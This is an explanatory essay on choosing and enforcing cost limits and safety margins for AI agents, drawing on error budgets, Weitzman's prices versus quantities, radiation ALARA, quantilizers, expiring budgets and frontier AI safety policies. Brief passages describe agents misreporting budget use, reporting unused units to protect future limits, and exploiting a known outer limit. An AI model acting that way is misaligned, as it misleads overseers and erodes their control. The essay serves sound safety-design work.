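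The next step is to independently remeasure how much of the budget some of those runs used. If the new measurements also cluster just under the limit, the agent is using its budget as reported, and the remaining concern is whether the limit is low enough. If they are spread out and many lie above the limit, as in Gujarat, the reports are false. A few small excesses may only be measurement error, which a margin can allow for. The auditor can also change the limit for some runs and see whether the cluster moves with it.

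Auditors should also recheck some agents whose reports don't cluster near the limit. Someone who makes up a figure can just as easily report half the limit, and a dishonest reporter who knows that auditors look for clusters has good reason to.

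## Choosing the level and form of a cost limit

An audit can show how much cost an agent caused but not whether its limit was low enough, so designers have to judge that before they deploy the agent. Because many agents end up close to their limits, a reasonable starting assumption is that all of them will. A limit is then acceptable if the designers could accept the result of every copy of the agent using its whole limit in every period.

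The total harm in that case is

N × T × d × h

where N is the number of copies, T is the number of periods, d is the limit for one copy in one period, and h is the average harm from one unit of cost. Suppose a company runs 2,000 delivery robots, each robot makes 30 trips a day, and the limit is 25 contacts per trip. If every robot uses its full limit, the fleet makes 1.5 million contacts a day. If one contact in 100,000 injures someone, that means 15 injuries a day.

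A trial with a single robot would give little warning. At 750 contacts a day, the robot would injure someone about once every 133 days, so a two-month trial would probably end without an injury.

The company can also work backwards from the harm it is willing to tolerate. If it tolerates one injury every 30 days, the fleet can make 100,000 contacts over 1.8 million trips. The limit is then about 0.056 contacts per trip, or one contact in every 18 trips. If the company later doubles its fleet, it has to halve the limit, or the harm will double even though every robot still complies.

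Low use by some copies may not offset high use by others, because copies of one model have the same training and may react to an unusual event in the same way. Suppose each of 1,000 copies causes 20 units of cost a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The daily total averages 20,000, and its standard deviation is 158 if the copies vary independently but 5,000 if they all vary together. The full-spending rule doesn't rely on offsetting, as long as the limit holds for each copy in each period and not just on average.

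The rule can be wasteful when agents need their budgets at different times. Suppose each of 100 agents needs 10 units on one day in 20, and none on other days. Separate limits of 10 allow a total of 1,000 units a day, although only about five agents need any on a typical day. If their needs are independent, a shared pool of 100 units would meet them all on about 99% of days and cut the largest possible total by 90%. The agents' software would have to check the pool before each use, as the researchers' modified payment software did in the customer-service experiment.

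### Error budgets

Some engineers want their teams to use the whole budget. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's book on keeping online services running, explains how the company sets a reliability target for each service. A service with a 99.99% target that receives 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them, an allowance Google calls an error budget. Google wants a service to beat its target only slightly, and treats the target as "both a minimum and a maximum". If a service has far fewer failures, its team has missed chances to add features or cut running costs.

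The team that develops a service and the team that runs it agree on a budget for failures each quarter. A monitoring system counts the failures, including those with outside causes, such as a network outage. The developers can release new software while some of the budget remains. If it runs out, releases stop until engineers have made the service more reliable, so developers have their own reason to test more carefully when little of the budget is left.

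This works because the saturation premise is close to true for failed requests. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service with 99.99% reliability from one with 99.999%. Google can also put a price on failures. For a service that earns $1 million, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less.

Even in software, one budget can't cover every kind of failure. An app that stores people's contacts might fail to show a profile picture, or it might show one user's private contacts to another. Each could count as one error, but Google considers the second serious enough to shut down the whole service until engineers have fixed it. An error budget suits failures that are minor, reversible and similar to one another. Injuries are none of these, so it is good when an allowance for injuries goes unused.

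Google has also found that people plan around a system's actual performance rather than its stated target. *Service Level Objectives* describes Chubby, an internal Google system so dependable that other teams came to rely on it too heavily. Google responded with planned outages. Google Cloud describes a similar problem with a set of test servers that could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to respond. Important services gradually came to depend on these servers, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm.

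The same could happen with an agent that usually causes 5 units of cost under a limit of 25. People may remove other safeguards because 5 units seem harmless, and then have no protection if a new version of the agent uses all 25. Google can remind people of the real target with a short outage, but designers can't cause injuries as a reminder, so they should lower the limit towards the level that people have come to rely on.

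### Finding where extra cost stops paying

If designers can estimate the harm from each unit of cost, they can use the return-cost frontier to choose a limit. They train or test the agent at several limits, record its average cost and reward at each, and calculate how much extra reward each extra unit of cost brings. The table gives invented results for an agent that uses its whole limit. It assumes that the harm from one unit of cost cancels the benefit of 0.3 points of reward.

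| Cost limit | Reward | Extra reward per extra unit of cost | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | – | 4.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 40 | 21 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 80 | 22 | 0.025 | −2 |

The best limit in the table is 20. Raising it to 40 would add 3 points of reward but 6 points of harm, so each extra unit of cost would earn 0.15 points and do 0.3 points of harm. The average reward per unit of cost would be misleading here, because at a limit of 40 it is still 0.53, which is more than 0.3.

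Spoor and colleagues used slopes like these to recommend limits for each of their eight tasks, such as 15 and 40 for the Goal task and 20 and 150 for Circle. They chose at least one limit from a steep part of each frontier and one from a flatter part, so that researchers could compare training methods under both conditions. These limits can't be taken as safe levels, because a frontier shows what the agent gains from extra contacts but not how much harm they do.

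Designers should compare the last column across all the limits they test, rather than stop at the first flat stretch. Hopper's frontier, for example, became steep again after a flat stretch. Mixing policies should prevent such a dip, so training had probably not found the best policies there.

Differences between training runs make the slopes uncertain. With ten runs at each limit and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the 3-point gain from raising the limit to 40 has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If designers can't tell whether a higher limit improves the reward, they should choose the lower one, because cost will probably rise with the limit either way.

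Designers can use the frontier to justify a lower limit than the full-spending rule permits, but not a higher one. They also need to update the frontier whenever they change the model, because a more capable agent may earn the same reward at a lower cost, or gain reward from extra cost that previously brought it none.

### A limit or a price

Designers who know that each unit of cost does 0.3 points of harm could set a price instead of a limit, by subtracting 0.3 points from the agent's reward for each unit. If they also knew exactly how much reward the agent gained from each unit, a limit could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out whether a price or a limit is better when a regulator is unsure of these amounts.

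He wrote about producing something useful, such as clean air, but his result also applies to limiting something harmful. Suppose the reward from one more unit of cost falls by a with each unit already used, and the harm from one more unit rises by b. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the reward from an extra unit. The expected advantage of a price over a limit is then approximately

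Δ = σ²(a − b) / (2a²)

The price is better if a is larger than b, and the limit is better if b is larger.

For example, suppose the designers expect an extra unit of cost to earn 30 points at first and 1 point less for each unit already used, while every unit does 10 points of harm. The best level is then 20 units, which they can get with either a limit of 20 units or a penalty of 10 points per unit. If every unit actually earns 5 points more than they expected, the best level is 25 units. An agent with the penalty goes up to 25, but an agent with the limit stops at 20, and the result is 12.5 points worse. If every unit earns 5 points less than expected, the best level is 15 units. The agent with the penalty stops there, but the agent with the limit still uses all 20, and the result is again 12.5 points worse.

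The limit does better if harm rises quickly. Suppose an extra unit still does 10 points of harm at the 20-unit level, but this harm increases by 2 points with each further unit. If rewards are 5 points higher than expected, the agent again goes to 25 units under the price. The last unit then earns 10 points and does 20 points of harm. Overall, the limit is better by 12.5 points.

Catastrophe risk usually favours a limit over a price because harm can jump at a particular level. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Suppose a hospital's computer system fails when agents send it more than 100 requests a second. A price that leads to 90 requests a second on some days and 110 on others would be a disaster, even if the average were right. The hospital clearly needs a hard limit, though Weitzman's formula can't give the size of the advantage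 here because it assumes smooth curves and small errors.

A price is also risky when the reward from each extra unit of cost hardly falls as cost rises, so that a is close to zero. A small error in the price then has a large effect, as it did for the driving robot with a fixed penalty. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than limits can. A limit also has an advantage if cost does the most harm in the same situations where an agent gains most from causing it.

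Many independent agents favour a price, because the agents that gain most can use more and their variations partly cancel out. In the example with rising harm, spreading the same activity over 100 independent agents would make the price better by 12.25 points. If the 100 agents all varied together, the limit would still be better by 12.5 points. Copies of one model probably fall between these cases, since they have the same training but work on different tasks. According to *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019), when governments regulate pollution that crosses their borders, each can still choose between a price and a limit by comparing its own two slopes, if the uncertainties in different places are independent.

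Designers can also combine a penalty on every unit of cost with a limit that the agent must not exceed. The penalty gives the agent a reason to keep the cost low, and the limit protects against an error in setting the penalty. Weitzman left such combinations out because complicated instructions are hard to write and follow, but that matters less for software. Penalizing the language-model agents from the first token reduced their success only slightly. However, a penalty requires someone to measure every unit, while a limit may need only a check that the agent stayed below it.

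### A limit with a duty to go lower

Radiation protection combines a limit with a less precise incentive to stay below it. US rules for nuclear sites set a maximum dose for each worker and also require employers to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). ORISE's *Supplementary Definitions* describes ALARA as "not a dose limit but a process" for getting doses as far below the limit as is reasonable, given social, technical and economic considerations. Sites also set several control levels below the legal limit, and a worker needs approval from a more senior person to exceed each one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2024 Summary* assesses the department's sites against both the limits and ALARA.

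Very few workers exceed the limits on radiation dose. In Canada, 6 of 147,342 monitored workers received more than the limit of 50 millisieverts in 2003 (Sont, 2005), and 10 of 142,767 did in 2004 (Health Canada, 2006). *A study of worker dose distributions* (Johnston, Brenot and Kendall) found that doses were generally well below the international limits, and that most were under 15 millisieverts a year.

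These figures don't show whether doses cluster just below the limit. At a Japanese demonstration reactor, individual doses mostly followed a log-normal distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. Where a dose limit applied, the highest doses departed from this pattern and clustered close to the limit. The limit seems to have been binding for the most exposed workers, some of whom would probably have exceeded it otherwise.

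Doses were low partly because many monitored jobs involve little radiation, and not only because of ALARA. But in one standard reference distribution from that period, the average dose is a tenth of the 50-millisievert limit, so the total dose would be ten times as high if every worker received the limit. As with the FDA's defect levels, designers who borrow such a limit for their agents also have to adopt the duty to stay as far below it as is reasonably achievable, or else set a much lower limit.

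An agent can't reliably follow an instruction to keep harm "reasonably" low unless someone decides how much reward it should give up to avoid one unit of harm. Control levels are easier to copy. For example, an agent might use up to 5 units freely, but need an operator's approval to go up to 15 and a manager's approval to go up to 25. These levels help only if the operator and manager sometimes refuse.

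### Raising an allowance slowly

Designers may have little idea how much impact an agent needs for its task, or how much a catastrophe would involve. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, analysed this problem in an online essay. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, considers an agent that chooses the plan with the highest value of

u − I/R

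Suppose an agent chooses the plan that maximizes u − I/R, where u is the plan's usefulness according to the agent's goal, from 0 to 1, I is its measured impact on the world, and R is the impact allowance. If R is very small, the agent does nothing. As R rises, it starts to choose plans with more impact, and eventually it ignores impact. The agent prefers a more useful plan with more impact when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra usefulness.

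TurnTrout's advice is to start with a small R and raise it slowly until the agent does the job well enough. This is safe only if satisfactory plans appear well before catastrophic ones. The essay therefore requires a buffer, α, such that

R_cat ≥ (1 + α) × R_sat

R_sat is a value of R by which a satisfactory plan is certain to have appeared, and R_cat is a value below which no catastrophic plan can appear. Designers can guarantee the buffer without listing every plan if

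(I_cat / I_sat) × (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

I_cat is the lowest impact that any catastrophe could have, and I_sat is the highest impact among the satisfactory plans, excluding any that are strictly worse than another plan. The usefulness of the satisfactory plans ranges from u_low to u_high.

In TurnTrout's numerical example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of satisfactory plans, whose usefulness varies by 0.3. The left side is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α is 2. If satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 1, one appears by R = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, and no catastrophe can appear before R = 10.

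A stricter calculation gives a larger buffer. Suppose the least useful satisfactory plan has a usefulness of 0.4. A catastrophic plan can be at most 0.6 more useful than that and has at least 9 more units of impact, so it can't appear before R = 9/0.6 = 15. That is 4.5 times the value by which a satisfactory plan appears. TurnTrout calls this "4.5-buffering", but by the essay's definition α is 3.5.

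The buffer, which is the ratio of R_cat to R_sat, determines how quickly designers can raise R. If R_sat is 3.3 and R_cat is about 10, they can double R at each step without jumping over the safe range, since the first value above 3.3 will be below 6.7. If they multiplied R by five, they could go from 3 to 15. The first value matters too, because the ratio doesn't determine how large R_cat is, and R = 1 could already be too high. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time.

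In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson argues for a hard limit instead, because a plan with enormous usefulness could outweigh any penalty. TurnTrout replies that usefulness can't exceed 1. If doing nothing has no impact and a usefulness of at least zero, the agent will never choose a plan with an impact above R, because the penalty would be greater than 1. The penalty therefore creates a hard limit too. It also leaves the agent with no reason to use the rest of its allowance for a small gain. Neither protection is certain if the agent's reward has no upper bound.

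Google gives the opposite advice for reliability targets, which is to start with loose ones and tighten them later. Engineers can recover from a week with too many failed requests, but an impact allowance that is too loose could cause a catastrophe on the first attempt, leaving no chance to tighten it. TurnTrout's method still depends on a measure that gives every catastrophe a high impact, and according to the essay, estimates of the ratio between impacts will be informal.

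### Staying close to a trusted policy

A limit on measured cost doesn't cover harm that nobody measures. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead limits how far an agent can depart from a policy that people already trust (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). The designers start with a base policy, such as the actions human staff would take and the probability of each. They rank these actions by expected reward and choose a fraction q. The agent then picks at random from the top fraction q rather than always taking the best action.

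Suppose staff are equally likely to make any of 1,000 decisions. With q = 0.1, the agent picks one of the best 100 at random, so each of those has a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. No decision becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

If staff decisions do 2 dollars of harm on average, an agent with q = 0.1 does at most 20 dollars of harm per decision on average, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 200. Harm reaches these levels only if all the harmful decisions are among those with the highest expected reward. If harm is unrelated to reward, the average stays at 2 dollars. To guarantee an average of at most 25 dollars, the designers need a q of at least 2/25, or 0.08.

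The bound applies to every kind of harm, including harm that nobody measures, such as broken vases. But it applies per decision, so designers have to multiply it by the number of decisions. If staff would take a catastrophic action once in a million decisions, an agent with q = 0.01 might take it once in 10,000. A thousand copies that each make ten decisions a day could cause one catastrophe a day on average.

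Some harm comes only from a combination of decisions. Suppose it occurs when two separate decisions both fall in the top eighth by expected reward. Staff who choose independently would cause it 1 time in 64. An agent that uses q = 1/8 for each decision would cause it every time, which is 64 times as often rather than 8 times. The bound of 8 still holds for harm that adds up from one decision to the next. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. They also depend heavily on the choice of base policy.

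### Budgets that expire

Limits usually apply to a fixed period, such as an episode or a quarter, and the date when a budget resets can affect how people use it. Most US federal agencies have to spend their budgets by the end of the financial year or return the money. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies' spending on contracts in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounts for about 9% of the year's contract spending, compared with the 2% it would account for if spending were even.

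Agencies don't know what they will need later in the year, so they can be cautious and keep some money in reserve. If the need never arises, they have to spend the reserve quickly, often on worse projects. In their working paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) report that year-end information technology projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to receive a quality score below the central value.

The Department of Justice is an exception. Since 1992, according to Chicago Booth Review (2013), it has been able to carry over unused money from its information technology (IT) budget, up to 4% of annual revenue. Its IT spending did not jump at the end of the year, and the quality of its IT projects did not fall. Its other spending, which had no carryover, rose more at the end of the year, though evidence from one department is not conclusive. The working paper estimates that letting agencies carry money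 over could bring gains of up to 13%.

An agent with an expiring harm budget has a similar incentive. It may save its allowance for a valuable opportunity, then use what is left on the last day for almost no benefit. This is worse than wasting money on computers, because the agent would have done less harm by leaving the allowance unused.

Carrying over the full amount would let an agent with a limit of 10 units a month use none for 11 months and then 120 in the twelfth. A cap on the carry-over, like the one at the Department of Justice, prevents this. Designers can also apply the limit to the most recent 30 days, so that each unit becomes available again 30 days after the agent used it and no large allowance expires on a single date. If a company runs many copies of an agent with fixed periods, it should at least give them different reset dates, so that they don't all rush to use their budgets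 on the same day.

### Limits that depend on past use

An agency that returns money may also receive less the next year, because Congress can take the return as a sign that the budget was too large. Chicago Booth Review describes this as a reason to spend whatever is left, whether or not the spending is justified.

Suppose a company's agent can do this year's work with 60 of its 100 units, and a regulator will set next year's limit equal to this year's use. The company thinks it has a 50% chance of needing all 100 units next year, in which case it would lose 1 point for each missing unit. If it uses only 60 now, it can expect to lose 20 points next year. It therefore does better to use the other 40 units this year, even on work that loses just under 20 points. It could also hide its savings by reporting units it never used, and an auditor who looks only for under-reporting would miss this.

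An agent that learns to maximize its reward within one episode has no reason to protect next year's limit, but the people who run it do, and they can adjust its training or its reports to that end. An agent that plans over longer periods, and is told in its instructions how the company will set future limits, might act to protect the limit without their help.

Google advises its teams not to base a reliability target on current performance. A regulator can similarly fix the limit for several years in advance and review it using measured harm and separate tests of the frontier. Liebman and Mahoney make a related suggestion that Congress promise not to cut an agency's future budget for carrying money over.

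Limits can also drift upwards. Google lets a team loosen its reliability target if the target makes it hard to release new features. Loosening a harm limit for the same reason would reward pressing against it. A constrained optimizer will often use its whole budget whatever the level, so full use is not evidence that the budget is too small.

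## How large a safety margin to leave

Once designers have chosen a limit, they still have to decide whether to train the agent to that limit or to a lower one. Training often misses its target by a little, and runs with the same settings end at different costs. A margin allows for both:

training limit = true limit − expected overshoot − z × standard deviation

The expected overshoot is how far the average run ends above the limit used in training, and it is negative if the average run ends below that limit. The standard deviation measures how much runs vary, and z depends on the share of runs that must comply. If costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), z is 1.645 for 95% of runs and 2.33 for 99%.

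In the Button task, the ten robots that Spoor and colleagues trained to a limit of 25 overshot it by 1.73 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2.30. Under a normal distribution, only about 23% of such runs would comply. For 95% to comply, the training limit should be

25 − 1.73 − 1.645 × 2.30 ≈ 19.5

if the overshoot and the spread stay the same at the lower limit.

This margin of 5.5 units would lower the robot's score by about 1.5 points out of 5.6, because the score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra unit of cost between the two limits tested, 10 and 25.

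The same calculation gives very different margins for other tasks.

| Task | True limit | Average cost | Standard deviation | Training limit for 95% | Estimated loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 23.6 | 1.4 of 22.8 |
| Button | 25 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 19.5 | 1.5 of 5.6 |
| Circle | 25 | 19.9 | 7.7 | 17.3 | None |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 315.4 | 190.7 | 171 | 150 of 2,940 |

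The Circle and HalfCheetah agents need the largest margins in the table because their runs vary so much. Both averaged well below their limits, so a designer who looked only at averages would see no need for a margin. The HalfCheetah figure is only a rough guide, since a normal distribution with that agent's average and spread would give about 5% of runs a negative cost, which is impossible.

### How far to trust the calculation

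The overshoot in the Button task changes with the limit. Under a limit of 10, the runs ended 2.2 units below it on average. If the overshoot and the spread change steadily between the two limits, a training limit of about 20.9 would be low enough.

A bigger problem is that ten runs give only rough estimates of the average and the spread. Statisticians allow for this by replacing z with a larger number, called a tolerance factor. For ten runs it is 2.91, which gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will comply. The training limit then falls to 16.6. With 50 runs the factor is 2.07, and if the average and spread stayed the same, the training limit would be 18.5, so the forty extra runs would recover about 2 units of budget.

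Designers may also doubt that costs follow a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality covers a distribution of any shape if z is 4.36. That would put the training limit at 13.2 and reduce the score by more than half, even if the ten runs had given the exact average and spread.

### Four sources of error

The standard deviation of 2.30 covers only differences between training runs. Costs also vary from episode to episode, tests measure them imperfectly, and conditions in use differ from those in testing.

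Variation between episodes matters most when each episode has to meet the limit. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) proves that designers can't work out the chance of an overrun from each step's costs alone. Suppose a task has two steps, and each has a 50% chance of costing 1. The chance that the total exceeds a limit of 1 is 1 in 2 if one coin toss decides both steps, and 1 in 4 if each step has its own toss. With ten steps and a limit of 9, the chances are 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,024. The average cost is the same either way, so designers need to record each episode's total cost.

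If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 20, their average over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 2. With 1,600 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.5. More testing can help designers choose which of their trained agents to use, but it doesn't make training runs more alike.

Designers can't measure the gap between testing and real use until they have data from real use. Before then, they can require the agent to meet its limit in the worst of a set of plausible environments. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) does this and adds a slack term, so that training begins to correct the agent before its worst-case cost reaches the limit. The protection covers only environments in the set.

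The margin can also change as conditions do. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method that forecasts how much traffic is about to change and compares this with the changes a simulated driver recovered from safely in training. If the forecast change is larger, the method lowers the risk it allows for each action. In tests where traffic conditions switched often, it mainly reduced violations shortly after a switch.

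To combine these errors, designers should add the expected overshoots but not the standard deviations. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. With standard deviations of 2.3 between runs, 2 in measurement and 3 between testing and use, the combined standard deviation is 4.3, and the margin for 95% compliance is about 7 units. Setting a separate margin for each error would require 12 units in total. Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way.

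### Why the chosen policy looks safer than it is

Designers often train many policies, measure the cost of each and keep the best one that seems to comply. Kim and Jang point out that this choice is biased even if every measurement is right on average, because a policy is more likely to pass if the measurement happens to underestimate its cost.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the bias for a single candidate. The paper is about AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help, but the same calculation applies to costs. Suppose a policy has a true cost of 27, the limit is 25, and measurements have a standard deviation of 2. The policy passes about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too low by 1.53 standard deviations on average, or about 3 units, so the policy appears to cost about 24, one unit below the limit.

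With 20 such policies, none of which complies, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass.

The effect remains even when some candidates comply. Suppose designers have 11 policies with true costs of 20, 21 and so on up to 30, and policies with higher costs earn more reward. The designers measure each cost with the same error as before and choose the policy with the highest reward among those that pass. The best choice would be the policy with a true cost of exactly 25. The chosen policy's true cost averages 25.5, although its measured cost averages 23.5, and it breaks the limit 47% of the time.

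More candidates make this worse, so a margin that is large enough for a few may be too small for many. The table compares a test limit of 25 with a limit of 21.7, which leaves the usual 95% margin for measurement error.

| Number of policies | Test limit | Chance that the chosen policy breaks the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (one at each cost) | 25 | 47% |
| 110 (ten at each cost) | 25 | 99.8% |
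| 11 | 21.7 | 2% |
| 110 | 21.7 | 19% |

A simple remedy is to measure the chosen policy again in new episodes. The second measurement is unbiased because it didn't influence the choice. If designers keep rejecting policies that fail the second measurement until one passes, a weaker bias returns.

Designers can also collect enough data to make large errors unlikely for every candidate at once. Kim and Jang use a standard inequality to bound the error in each policy's estimated chance of going over budget. Keeping that error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 independent episodes for one policy, or about 1,660 per policy for a hundred policies at once. The bound assumes that the test episodes are typical of real use.

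### Underestimated costs during training

A similar bias can arise inside the training program. Many programs learn to estimate the future cost of each action and, when the agent is over its limit, favour the action with the lowest estimate. If three actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages 8.3. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these errors can build up, because the program uses the estimate for one situation to calculate estimates for others.

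Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimates of two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with the true cost, which they found by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments. This made dangerous actions with high rewards look safe, so the agents kept trying them.

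Gao and colleagues reduce the bias by storing unsafe situations in a memory and raising the estimated cost of situations that resemble them. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead makes several estimates of the cost and uses a cautious upper value. Both methods add the margin to the estimated cost rather than lowering the limit. This can be more precise because it adds caution where the program is likely to be wrong, whereas a lower limit applies to everything the agent does.

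The ordinary Lagrangian rule partly corrects for underestimated costs because it sets the penalty from the costs of actual episodes. The overshoot measured in finished runs already includes any remaining bias, so a designer who uses it to set the margin should not subtract that bias again.

### Margins with a mathematical guarantee

Some researchers want an agent to stay within its limit throughout training, which matters if it learns on real equipment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint tightening to do this. The program generates many models of how the world might respond to the agent's actions, then accepts only policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ in every model, where d is the true limit and Δ is the margin.

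The argument takes two steps. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to reality. The margin then covers the remaining difference between that model and the real world, so a policy that meets the tighter limit in every model also meets the true limit in reality. The margin is

Δ = ζ × √n × T² × C / σ

where ζ is the largest error in the closest model, n is the number of quantities that describe the agent's situation, T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the highest possible cost of one step, and σ is the size of the random noise.

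The margin grows with the square of the episode's length, so keeping it small on long tasks requires a very accurate model. If a robot takes 1,000 steps per episode, incurs a cost of at most 1 per step, and has a state described by four numbers, a margin of 5 units would require a model error no larger than 2.5 millionths of the noise.

The proof also assumes that designers know a bound on the error of their initial model, and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that bound. The second assumption is common. According to *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024), the first efficient algorithm to guarantee no violations during learning also needed a known policy with an expected cost below the budget. Without such a policy, an agent has no safe way to collect its first data.

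In practice, Vignola and colleagues use far fewer models than the proof requires. On two simulated balancing tasks, their agents stayed within the limit throughout training. Agents that had to meet the limit only in the average model broke it on both. They also trained a remote-controlled car to drive around a stack of tyres, with a limit on the energy lost in collisions. The car stayed within this limit in three training runs, but it used neural networks that the proof doesn't cover.

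### Changing the budget during training

Other methods start with one budget and move towards another. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* begins with a strict budget and raises it. A control program increases the budget when costs are well below it and reduces the budget when costs are well above it. The method starts with a strict budget because, in the paper's experiments, agents with lower budgets had smaller bursts of cost while they were learning.

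Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, do the reverse and start with a loose budget, because an agent under a strict one can settle early on a policy that is safe but achieves little. Their program first looks for the highest reward within the current budget, then for the lowest cost that keeps this reward, and that cost becomes the next budget. The agent may exceed the desired limit during training, so the method suits simulators better than real equipment.

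Neither method leaves a margin at the end. The method that starts with a strict limit later allows the full budget, and Ma, Ji and Gao's program raises the budget again if the agent settles far below the desired level. Designers who want a final margin therefore have to use the lower training limit as the target for either method.

### Reducing variation instead

Chemical engineers call the margin between a plant's operating target and its limit a back-off. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) recommends the smallest back-off that keeps the plant within its limit with the chosen probability. A larger one reduces performance and, if too large, may leave no workable way to run the process. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) finds the right size by simulating many runs and adjusting the back-off until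 the target share of runs comply. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses multipliers to adjust its back-offs.

This avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it takes many runs. Spoor and colleagues needed about 23 core-hours for each run, so trying five training limits with 50 runs each would take about 5,750 core-hours. That is feasible for a small simulated robot, but training a large language model 250 times is not.

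Engineers can also reduce the variation. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C at least 99% of the time, and its temperature has a standard deviation of 2°C. The operators have to aim for 95.3°C. If a better controller halves the variation, they can aim for 97.7°C, which may make the reaction faster and the plant more profitable.

The same is true of the Button robot. If more consistent training halved the standard deviation to 1.15, the training limit could rise from 19.5 to 21.4. This would raise the score by about half a point, but it would also raise the average cost from 21.2 to 23.1. A reactor at 97.7°C may be no more dangerous than one at 95.3°C, but if each contact does the same harm, the more consistent robots would do 9% more harm. In that case, designers could keep the old training limit and use the improvement to make violations rarer.

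### Enforcing the tighter limit

A safety margin protects against error only if the agent has to stay within the tighter limit. A Lagrangian method ensures this automatically, because the training program applies only that limit.

Suppose a language-model agent's instructions ask it to use at most 20 units, but it also learns that software will stop it only at 25. If there is no penalty for going over 20 before then, an agent that cares only about its task should treat 25 as the limit. It will then have no margin left when a measurement is wrong or conditions change. Drivers behave similarly if they know that the police ignore speeds up to 10% over the limit.

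Hiding the outer limit is a weak solution, since an agent might find it in a handbook or discover it by trial and error. Attaching a consequence to the inner limit is safer. Software could refuse any action that would take the recorded cost above 20, and keep the other 5 units for costs that it records too late or not at all. A large enough penalty for exceeding the inner limit could also work.

People can use up a margin too. If a company's agents have run at 20 units for a year without an accident, a manager may see the remaining 5 as wasted capacity. It helps to record which errors the margin covers, so that anyone who wants to reduce it has to show that those errors have become smaller.

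### Safety buffers in AI developers' policies

Many AI developers have published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with safety policies, and under most of these policies, developers compare test results with the thresholds. A model may cross a threshold between two tests, so a developer needs a warning level some distance below the threshold.

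The safety margin should depend on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. If a model's score on some dangerous skill rises by 3 points a month and tests are four months apart, the margin has to be at least 12 points, plus an allowance for error in the test. If the score starts rising twice as fast, the developer has to double the 12 points or test every two months.

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better algorithms. It aimed for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase, so that a model that had just passed one test would not reach the threshold before the next.

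Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a safety buffer but gives no number for it. The company defines "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or move these thresholds if progress suggests that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Version 2.0, from February 2025, used almost the same wording. The 2026 version adds lower "tracked" levels in some areas for significant but less severe risks.

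When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines it more closely and prepares a response. If the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold as part of that response. This can be reasonable, because the first threshold may have been too cautious. But the selection effect applies here too. The company is more likely to judge a model to be far from the critical level when it has underestimated the model's abilities, so the cases where it raises the threshold will include a disproportionate share of these mistakes. A minimum buffer, fixed in advance, would limit how much of the margin they use up.

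The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies less on tests specified in advance. The company writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe. The policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research have no numerical buffers.

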